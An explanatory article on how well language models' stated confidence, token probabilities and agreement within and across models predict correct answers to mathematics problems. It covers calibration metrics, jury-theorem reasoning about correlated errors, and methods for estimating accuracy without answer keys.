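# How well confidence and agreement between language models predict correct answers in mathematics

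## What calibration means for an answer to a mathematical problem

Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to predictions or answers matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. Likewise, a language model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters most to people who cannot check the answer. An engineer who wants the value of a difficult integral, or a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture holds, usually has no answer key and must judge from other signs whether to rely on the result.

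Such a user may also have twenty answers and time to check only five. She would want to check the five most likely to be wrong, and for this only the order of the confidence figures matters, not their size. Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. It differs from calibration, and a signal can have either property and entirely lack the other.

### How a model arrives at a final answer

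A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol. From the text so far the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, write the probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for a problem $x$ as a product over its tokens:

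$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

They then split the output into reasoning tokens, which contain the working, and answer tokens, which contain the final answer. The working for a school problem may fill a paragraph. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through many steps before answering, can produce thousands of tokens of working.

A language model samples each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours the most likely tokens. Two runs of one model on the same problem can therefore end in different answers, so "the model's answer" means one sample among many possible ones. Careful studies average over several samples.

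The product above is the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is right. A correct solution can be phrased in an enormous number of ways, each of them very improbable. The probability of the answer tokens alone can instead be too high. Once the working has reached "so x = 12", the model is nearly certain to write "12" on the last line, whether or not the working was sound. Ma and colleagues also distinguish the likelihood of a text from the probability that its answer is correct.

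Mathematics suits this research because an answer to a problem with a known solution can be scored as 1 or 0, whereas correctness in open conversation is often a matter of taste. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe how they grade answers on MathArena, their platform for testing models on mathematics. The prompt asks for the final answer in a box, and a parser extracts it and accepts any mathematically equivalent expression, so 1/2 and 0.5 both count. A model that ignores the format is asked a second time. In August 2026 they began using a language model for the comparison, and its verdicts matched the true label on 99.65% of earlier responses to their research-level question set. An answer counts as right whenever it matches the key, even if the model guessed it or reached it through a faulty derivation.

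Free-form answers have another advantage when the signal is agreement. If two models both miss a four-option question and each picks at random among the three wrong options, they will match one time in three. If the answer is instead an integer from 0 to 999, two random errors will match only about one time in a thousand, because there are 999 wrong answers. Real errors are not random, since two models can make the same mistake, but a match between two integers still carries much more information than a match on a multiple-choice question.

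### Signals of confidence

Stated confidence is a probability or rating that the model gives in words when asked how sure it is. Getting it takes little extra computation because one request returns both the answer and the confidence, and the method works on any model that accepts a prompt.

Behavioural confidence comes from what the model does. One source is token probability, usually an average over the output. Ma and colleagues compare several averages, among them the geometric mean

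$$c = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) \right)^{1/n}$$

which corrects for length, since a plain product punishes long solutions. The average can run over all tokens or over the answer tokens only. A relative of this method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". Both methods need access to the probabilities, which, as Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, point out, the companies behind the leading closed reasoning models generally do not provide.

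Self-agreement, which needs no such access, is the share of repeated samples from one model that give its most common answer. If 14 of 20 samples give the answer 12, self-agreement is 0.7. Papers often call this self-consistency.

Cross-model agreement compares answers from different models instead of repeated samples from one model. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) has several independently trained models each solve the problem once, without seeing one another's work. Liu measures agreement as the share of models that gave the most common answer, counting mathematically equal answers as the same. If three of four models match, agreement is 0.75.

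That 0.75 is the share of votes the answer received, and answers with that share need not be correct 75% of the time. The same applies to self-agreement and to averages of token probabilities. Whether these scores match the actual rate of correct answers must be measured separately from whether answers with higher scores are correct more often.

### Scoring the signals

Each of $N$ answers, numbered $j = 1, \dots, N$, has a confidence $c_j$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $z_j$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

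The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a meteorological journal in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

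$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} (c_j - z_j)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who gives 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. With $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{RW} \sum_{i\ \text{right}} \; \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \right)$$

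where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Coverage and selective accuracy describe what happens when a user sets a threshold $t$ and withholds every answer below it:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\#\{j : c_j \ge t\}}{N}, \qquad \text{selective accuracy}(t) = \frac{\#\{j : c_j \ge t,\ z_j = 1\}}{\#\{j : c_j \ge t\}}$$

With a good signal, selective accuracy rises quickly as coverage falls. Some papers, including *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), plot the error rate on the remaining answers against coverage and report the area under that curve, where smaller is better.

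Now suppose three models each answer the same ten problems, and each gets six right.

| Model | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

All of model A's answers fall into one bin, where average confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.6, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. Model B gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model C gives its six right answers a confidence of 0.95 and its four wrong answers 0.85, and the two values fall into separate bins. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in the first bin and 0.85 in the second, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

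By ECE, model B is the best of the three and model C the worst. But B gives every answer the same confidence, so any threshold either keeps all ten, at 60% accuracy, or withholds all ten. With model C, a threshold of 0.9 keeps exactly the six right answers, for 60% coverage and 100% selective accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note more generally, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report a result similar to model C's in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, where forecasts were much too high but still ranked the problems usefully.

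Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Given a batch of old answers with known outcomes, a user can learn that C's 0.95 means "right" and its 0.85 means "wrong", and relabel the figures. She can also turn A into B by relabelling 0.9 as 0.6. But no relabelling will make B discriminate, because B gives the same number every time. C is therefore usually the better model to have, provided the new problems resemble the old ones.

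The Brier score mixes the two properties. For a model that always gives the same confidence $c$ and has accuracy $a$, it works out as

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

For model B only the first term remains, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and model A's excess confidence adds another 0.09. Model B's 0.24 is only slightly better than the 0.25 from assigning 0.5 to every answer, which fairly reflects how little B offers. But C, the only model of the three that can sort its answers, scores worse than the other two, so a Brier score alone does not show when a model ranks its answers well but gives them poorly calibrated confidence values.

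ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With five equal bins instead of ten, both of C's confidence values fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1, where average confidence is 0.91, and the ECE drops from 0.37 to 0.31 with no change in the model. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overconfidence separately, as mean confidence minus accuracy, which is +0.30 for A, 0 for B and +0.31 for C. A low ECE also does not show that the answers are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, which has a calibration error of zero.

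Groups of models need three more measures. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 problems. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, they would both miss about 4. Suppose they in fact both miss 12. Error correlation expresses the excess. With error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and a share $q$ of problems that both miss, it is

$$\rho = \frac{q - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

which here is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. The all-wrong rate, the share of problems on which every model in the group is wrong, is 12%. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 3 of those 12 problems, the unanimous-error rate is 3%. The difference matters to a user with no key. On nine of the problems the models disagree, and the disagreement is a warning. On the other three there is no warning at all.

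### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of public sets.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Liu used 1,319 of them.
- MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection in the style of school competitions. *When2Think* (2026) explains that researchers set the 500 aside because other problems from MATH's test portion had gone into training data.
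- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Each paper, as *TeamTR* (2026) describes it, has 15 problems, three hours and no calculators. There are two papers a year, so a year's set has 30 problems, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999.
- OlympiadBench has 8,476 problems in mathematics and the sciences, in two languages and partly with images. *When2Think* and Liu both use 674 of them, in *When2Think*'s case English, text-only competition mathematics.
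- GPQA, the comparison from science, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and a harder "Diamond" subset of 198. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field get 65% of the full set right, and skilled outsiders with over half an hour on the web get 34%.

One year's AIME set has thirty problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Dividing thirty answers into ten bins leaves an average of three per bin, so an ECE from one pass through the set is very rough.

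### What saturation does to a calibration score

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Several of these sets are now saturated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME, and Dekoninck and colleagues have retired their competition sets. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models; its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%. Even models behind the frontier come close to the maximum on GSM8K and MATH-500. When Liu used agreement among a panel of such models to choose from one model's answers, the chosen answers were right 97.2% and 96.6% of the time, respectively. The figure for OlympiadBench was lower, at 72.6%, though a model that scores 97% on AIME would probably do much better.

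Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that evaluations meant to last for years now saturate in months. OpenAI's announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a set of problems that expert mathematicians wrote.

A model can look almost perfectly calibrated even when its confidence gives no information about which of its answers are correct. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.98 to every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) is the difference between 0.98 and its accuracy. Its ECE is therefore 0.63 on a test where it gets 35% of the answers right, 0.38 where it gets 60% right, and 0.01 where it gets 97% right.

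A real model can be well calibrated on one benchmark and poorly calibrated on another. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, before any calibration training. It got 94% right on GSM8K, with an ECE of 0.03, and 35% right on AIME 2025, with an ECE of 0.53. If its confidence was too high in every bin, as seems likely from the high figures it usually gives, its average confidence was about 98% on GSM8K and 88% on AIME 2025, a fall of about ten points while accuracy fell by 59. Its confidence was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones on AIME 2024, where its AUROC was 0.82 and its ECE was 0.43, than on GSM8K, where its AUROC was 0.68 despite the excellent ECE.

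Mei and colleagues looked for the same pattern across tests by having four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 state their confidence on five question sets, mostly outside mathematics. They then correlated each model's accuracy with its ECE across the five sets. A model whose confidence tracked its accuracy would show a correlation near zero. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking showed −1, as constant high confidence would produce, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the weakest correlation, −0.69. Five points per model is thin evidence for a correlation, but all four correlations were negative.

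A good calibration score from an easy test should therefore carry less weight. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that the mathematics questions were straightforward for nearly all of its fifteen models, and that these models' confidence was well calibrated on them. An exception, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had both poor accuracy and poor calibration. The other models' confidence may really track their reliability in mathematics, but a set of models that gave high confidence to every answer would have produced the same results, including the exception.

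AUROC only partly avoids the problem, because it compares confidence on correct and incorrect answers and so needs enough incorrect ones. A model with 97% accuracy makes about one mistake on a year's AIME problems, and an AUROC based on one wrong answer is almost uninformative. On GSM8K, the same accuracy leaves about 40 answers marked wrong, some of which may be errors in the answer key.

The informative results therefore come from tests that a model often fails. Older problem sets are still hard enough for weaker or older models, but those models' confidence may not behave like that of the newest ones. Testing the newest models requires research-level problems, for which answer keys are hard to obtain.

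## Theory: when agreement between solvers implies that they are right

A user without an answer key can give a problem to several models and see whether their answers match. How strongly a match suggests that the answer is correct depends on how accurate the models are, whether they tend to fail on the same problems, and whether they give the same wrong answer when they do. Probability theory shows how much each factor matters.

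### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest result on the subject in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each voter is right with the same probability $p > 1/2$, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The majority then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

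A majority of three is right when all three voters are right or exactly two are. For $p = 0.6$ the probability is

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

A majority of five such voters is right 68.3% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. The effect reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

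Independence is the doubtful assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other can still cast correlated votes, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method. Language models that solve a problem in separate sessions don't influence one another, but their training texts overlap, so they can all make the same mistake.

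Considering only problems that share a source of error, such as those on which the obvious approach fails, can make solvers' mistakes closer to independent. But most solvers get these problems wrong, which violates the assumption that each voter is right more than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a tension between independence and competence, and describes a weaker theorem that allows for it. The theorem lets accuracy vary from problem to problem, as long as it is above 1/2 by any given amount at least as often as it is below 1/2 by that amount. Majority votes of larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which a voter is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which the odds are even.

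Even in mathematics, where logic alone determines the correct answer, a group of mathematicians of any size can vote the wrong way on a conjecture if the considerations that come to mind most easily are misleading.

### Two solvers with the same answer

Condorcet's theorem gives the accuracy of a majority before anyone has seen the votes. A user who has seen two solvers give the same answer wants to know the chance that this answer is right. Two solvers can match because both are right, or because both are wrong in the same way. If $c$ is the chance that two wrong solvers give the same wrong answer, Bayes' rule gives

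$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{P(\text{both right})}{P(\text{both right}) + c \, P(\text{both wrong})}$$

Start with the most favourable assumptions. Each solver is right 60% of the time, errors are independent, and all wrong answers are equally likely. Both solvers are then right with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.4² = 0.16. On a four-option question $c$ is 1/3:

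$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.16/3} = 0.871$$

For an integer from 0 to 999 it is 1/999:

$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.16/999} = 0.9996$$

Under these assumptions, agreement can indicate a correct answer even when each solver is right less than half the time. If two solvers each get 10% of problems right, their matching answers would be correct 92.5% of the time on problems with integer answers, but only 3.6% of the time on four-option questions.

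But wrong answers in mathematics do not spread evenly over a thousand integers. A solver that counts ordered pairs where the problem asks for unordered ones arrives at a definite number, and anyone who makes the same slip arrives there too. Suppose a wrong solver gives one particular tempting answer half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other 998. Two wrong solvers now match with probability

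$$c = 0.5^2 + \frac{0.5^2}{998} = 0.25025$$

and the chance that a match is right falls to

$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.16 \times 0.25025} = 0.900$$

If a four-option question has an equally tempting wrong answer, a shared answer is right 85.7% of the time, so a single tempting answer removes most of the advantage of the integer format. The effect is far larger when the solvers are weak. For the pair that gets 10% of problems right, the chance that a shared answer is right drops from 92.5% to 4.7%, because nearly all their matches are now on the tempting answer.

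The remaining assumption is independence. The formula for error correlation, solved for the share $q$ of problems that both solvers miss, becomes

$$q = e_1 e_2 + \rho \sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

This is the product of the two error rates plus a term that grows with the correlation $\rho$. With error rates of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, both solvers are wrong on 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28 of the problems. Both are right on 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.28 = 0.48. If two solvers that are both wrong still choose their wrong answers separately, as before, then

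$$\frac{0.48}{0.48 + 0.28 \times 0.25025} = 0.873$$

| Assumptions (each solver 60% accurate) | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, wrong answers equally likely | 36% | 16% | 5.3% | 87.1% |
| Integer from 0 to 999, wrong answers equally likely | 36% | 16% | 0.02% | 99.96% |
| Integer, one tempting wrong answer | 36% | 16% | 4.0% | 90.0% |
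| Integer, one tempting wrong answer, error correlation 0.5 | 48% | 28% | 7.0% | 87.3% |

The last drop is small because correlated solvers also succeed together more often. Without a tempting answer, a correlation of 0.5 would leave the chance at 99.94%. Correlation lowers the chance mainly when the wrong answers coincide as well. If two solvers always give identical answers, right or wrong, a match carries no information and the chance is 60%. Liu combines accuracy, error correlation and the weight on particular answers in a closed-form law for whole panels.

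### Why an average can mislead on a hard problem

Two solvers can have an error correlation of 0.5 without sharing any flaw. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and each solver gets 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones right. Average accuracy is again 60%. Even if the solvers' errors are independent on each problem, both are wrong on (0.05² + 0.75²) / 2 = 28% of all problems, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.51.

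With the same tempting answer as before, a match is right 87% of the time over the whole set, but 99.9% of the time on the easy half and only 31% of the time on the hard half. The 31% figure is the right one to use for a hard problem, but a user may not know whether her problem is easy or hard.

More solvers would not help her. On a hard problem, each solver gives the right answer with probability 0.25 and the tempting one with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so the tempting answer wins the vote in a large enough group. But its share would settle near 37.5%, which is low enough to give her reason to doubt it.

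*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) turns this into a general threshold. If no single wrong answer ever receives more than a fraction $1/L$ of the wrong votes, then no wrong answer can receive more than $1/L$ of all votes, so any answer with a larger share must be right. In the example $L$ is 2, so an answer with more than half the vote would be right.

The threshold applies to the share an answer would get from an unlimited number of solvers, and a small sample tends to exaggerate the leader's share. For example, two solvers that match always show 100% agreement, whatever the underlying share. Measuring $L$ also requires knowing which answers are wrong, so it has to be done on problems with known answers, and the result may not carry over to other problems.

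Khanbayov and Kurban measured $L$ for three open models that read charts, by asking each model the same question about eight drawings of the same data. When a model's most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, so the leading wrong answer typically made up two thirds to three quarters of all the wrong ones. The wrong answers were therefore more concentrated than in the example above. However, about 70% of the questions had categorical answers, and mathematical problems with numerical answers leave more room for wrong answers to differ.

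### Limits on joint failure

Two error rates by themselves leave joint failure wide open. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true, and use limits that the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived:

$$\max(0,\ e_1 + e_2 - 1) \;\le\; q \;\le\; \min(e_1, e_2)$$

Both models cannot fail more often than the better one fails alone. If their error rates are 10% and 5%, joint failure is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% when errors are independent and at most 5%, a tenfold range. In the independent case the weaker model disagrees with the better one on 90% of the better one's errors. At the upper limit it repeats every one of them, and comparing the two exposes none. (These are claims with only two possible verdicts, so two models that are both wrong necessarily agree.)

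The correlation in this example cannot exceed 0.69, because a model that fails on 10% of claims cannot fail on exactly the same claims as one that fails on 5%. A correlation of 0.6 may therefore be close to the highest possible for two models with different accuracies, whereas two equally accurate models can reach 1. Gorbett and colleagues divide each correlation by its maximum for this reason.

Choosing a second model for its independence can also make joint failure more common if that model is less accurate. If a model with a 5% error rate is paired with one that has a 10% error rate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both fail on 2.5% of claims. Replacing the second model with one that has a correlation of only 0.2 but a 20% error rate raises joint failure to 2.7%.

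### Groups of three or more

The error rates of two models and the correlation between their errors determine how often both fail. With three models, the error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three fail, even if they are known exactly.

Suppose two groups of three models answer the same two-option questions, and each model is wrong on half of them. In group A, the number of wrong models is always even. All three are right on a quarter of the questions, and on each of the other three quarters a different pair is wrong while the third model is right. In group B, the number is always odd. Each model is the only one wrong on a quarter of the questions, and all three are wrong on the remaining quarter.

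| | Group A (even) | Group B (odd) |
|---|---|---|
| Each model wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Any given pair both wrong | 25% | 25% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 25% |
| Majority right | 25% | 75% |

In both groups, any two models are both wrong on 25% of the questions, the same rate as if their errors were independent, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But the three models in group A are never all wrong on the same question, while those in group B are all wrong on 25% of the questions. Three fully independent models would all be wrong on 12.5%.

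*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states the general result that, for three or more models, no statistic computed from pairwise correlations can determine the all-wrong rate. A vote, or any other rule that picks one of the models' answers, must be wrong when all the models are, so its accuracy cannot exceed one minus the all-wrong rate. Accuracy can also fall well below this limit. In group A the limit is 100%, but the majority is right only a quarter of the time, far less often than in group B, where the limit is 75%.

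Always-even errors are a mathematical curiosity. A more realistic way for groups to depart from what their pairs suggest is the common-shock model, in which a fraction $\pi$ of problems defeats every model and on the rest each model errs independently at a rate $\alpha_0$. In Chen's notation the error rate $\alpha$ of each model and the all-wrong rate $\beta$ of a group of $m$ models are

$$\alpha = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0, \qquad \beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^{\,m}$$

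and the correlation between any two models is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^2 - \alpha^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

As the group grows, the second term of $\beta$ vanishes and the all-wrong rate settles at $\pi$. Suppose a quarter of the problems defeats everyone and each model misses 20% of the rest. Its error rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the correlation works out at 0.5. For any pair, then, this case looks almost the same as the mixture of easy and hard problems above. For ten models the two are very different:

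| Models in the group | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, easy and hard problems | All wrong, common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.8% | 25% |

If each new language model has some chance of solving a hard problem, a large enough group will usually produce a right answer, even if a vote would not select it. Adding models does not help when none of them can solve the problem. Chen compares the common-shock model with a standard statistical model that has the same pairwise correlations, and proves that the standard model increasingly underestimates how often every language model in the group is wrong as the group grows. On competition mathematics, the measured rate was about 2.5 times the standard model's prediction.

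Joint failures do not by themselves show which mechanism caused them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports 38 items in one language-inference test on which all 32 models disagreed with the human reference label. If the models' errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be far below one. The count rules out independence, but it could arise because some items are harder than others, without any flaw that the models share.

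### All wrong, or wrong in the same way

A user who relies on full agreement cares more about the unanimous-error rate than the all-wrong rate, which can be far higher.

Suppose first that ten models face the common shock just described and that, on the quarter of problems none of them can solve, each gives the tempting wrong answer half the time and scattered wrong answers otherwise. All ten give the tempting answer to such a problem with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so they are unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of all problems. They are unanimously right on 0.75 × 0.8¹⁰ = 8.1% of all problems. When all ten agree, therefore, they are right 99.7% of the time.

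Suppose instead that every model gives the tempting answer every time on those same problems. The all-wrong rate is still 25%, and each model is as accurate as before. But the unanimous-error rate is now also 25%, and when all ten models agree, they are right only 24% of the time. Full agreement has risen from 8% of problems to 33%, which a user without an answer key could easily take as a sign that the models are reliable.

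When models disagree, one of them may be right or all may be wrong, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Counting agreements and disagreements also can't reveal when the models all give the same wrong answer. Measuring how often either kind of error occurs requires an answer key or an assumption that takes its place.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians were looking for assumptions under which agreement implies correctness well before language models existed. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates the error rates of people who compile patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The procedure alternates between estimating the probability of each possible true answer, given the reports and the current estimates of each observer's reliability, and re-estimating each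 observer's reliability from those probabilities. It assumes that the observers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Many later methods make the same assumption, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that failures shared between models violate it.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, adapt the procedure to language models. They give each model a single reliability $r$ and assume that its errors spread evenly over the other answers the group produced. If there are $m$ of those, a model's vote gets the weight

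$$w = \log \frac{r\,m}{1-r}$$

With four possible answers, a model of reliability 0.9 gets a weight of 3.3 and one of reliability 0.6 gets 1.5, so one strong model outvotes two weaker ones that agree. Nine small models combined this way got 76.9% of 1,560 questions right, 2.0 points more than the best of the nine and statistically indistinguishable from the same rule with weights from an answer key. Only 120 of the questions were mathematics problems, from GSM8K. Questions on which all the models agree are left out of the estimation because, under this statistical model, they carry no information about which models are reliable. A unanimous error therefore cannot lower any model's estimated reliability. Rozza and colleagues also tried a version with a "lure", a wrong answer that draws a whole group of models, but kept the assumption of independence as their default.

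For questions with two possible answers the logic is simple enough to do by hand. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so that their agreement rate is

$$A_{12} = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2q$$

If errors are independent, $q = e_1 e_2$, and the equation becomes $2A_{12} - 1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$. Three classifiers supply three such equations for three unknown error rates, and the solution is

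$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

Suppose the three pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so $e_1$ is either 0.1 or 0.9. The assumption that every classifier beats chance rules out 0.9. The same method gives error rates of 0.2 and 0.3 for the other two classifiers, and it doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers.

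Shared errors inflate the estimate of accuracy. If three models each answer 60% of two-option questions correctly and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, any two of them will agree on 76% of the questions. The formula then estimates each model's accuracy at 86%, because it counts the agreement from shared errors as skill.

If the errors of three classifiers may be dependent, there are four known agreement rates (one for each pair and one for all three) but seven unknown error rates, individual and joint, so infinitely many solutions fit. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution in which the errors are least dependent, and on two real data sets their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates. In one of these data sets, some classifiers judged a noun phrase by its spelling and others by the words around it, so there was a reason for their errors to differ.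 Language models that all read the same problem statement don't have their inputs separated in this way.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints, such as categories that exclude each other, so a set of predictions that violates them must contain an error. Gorbett and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of language models without assuming independence. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The contradictions then prove a shared error rate of at least 6%, but the other four shared errors can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth. The test therefore detects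 almost no errors in models that rarely contradict themselves, even if they share many.

Other work compares training runs of neural networks, mostly image classifiers. If two networks each have an error rate of $\varepsilon$, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0, if they make identical errors, to $2\varepsilon$, if they never err on the same image. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same images with different random seeds and found that the two copies disagreed at a rate close to $\varepsilon$.

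*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* proves that the error rate of a training run equals, on average, the rate at which two runs disagree, if the collection of possible runs is well calibrated. Consider images that 70% of runs label "cat" and 30% label "dog". Calibration means that 70% of these images really are cats and 30% are dogs. A run then errs with probability 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42, and two runs disagree with the same probability. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular in practice, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method is meant to replace. They also found that calibration gets worse as the runs disagree more, which is when a user most needs the estimate.

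*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) relies on an empirical pattern instead. If one plots networks' accuracies on a new kind of data against their accuracies on familiar data, the points often fall close to a straight line, after stretching the scale near 0 and 100%. When they do, the agreement rates between pairs of networks fall close to nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so one can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on the familiar data. Where the pattern held, the estimates were off by at most 2 percentage points on average. The pattern failed on images of tumour tissue and on photographs from wildlife cameras, but the agreement rates there did not form a clear line either, so a user could have detected the failure without labels.

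Applying this to unsolved mathematical problems requires assuming that the line for problems with known answers also holds for unsolved ones. Even then, it would give only each model's accuracy over a whole set of problems, not whether any particular answer is right.

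## Tests that ask models to state their confidence

A user with one model and no answer key can ask the model how sure it is of its answer. In mathematics, the stated confidence is often far too high, but some models still rate their correct answers well above their incorrect ones.

### How researchers ask

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt, with instructions to reason step by step through an AIME problem and then give a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The guess and the score go in separate pairs of tags so that a program can extract them. The prompt also includes a sample reply with a confidence of 80%.

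They tried two other ways of asking eight models for their confidence. Replacing the percentage with a number from 0.0 to 1.0 changed the expected calibration error (ECE) on AIME by less than 0.04 for every model. Asking for the confidence in a second round, after the model had answered, often made a larger difference. It cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.75 to 0.29, but raised that of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, from 0.14 to 0.17.

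Other researchers ask models to give a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, or state it in a phrase such as "somewhat high", which the researchers convert to a number. Zeng and colleagues note that stated confidence is now a common way to assess calibration, including on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-written questions.

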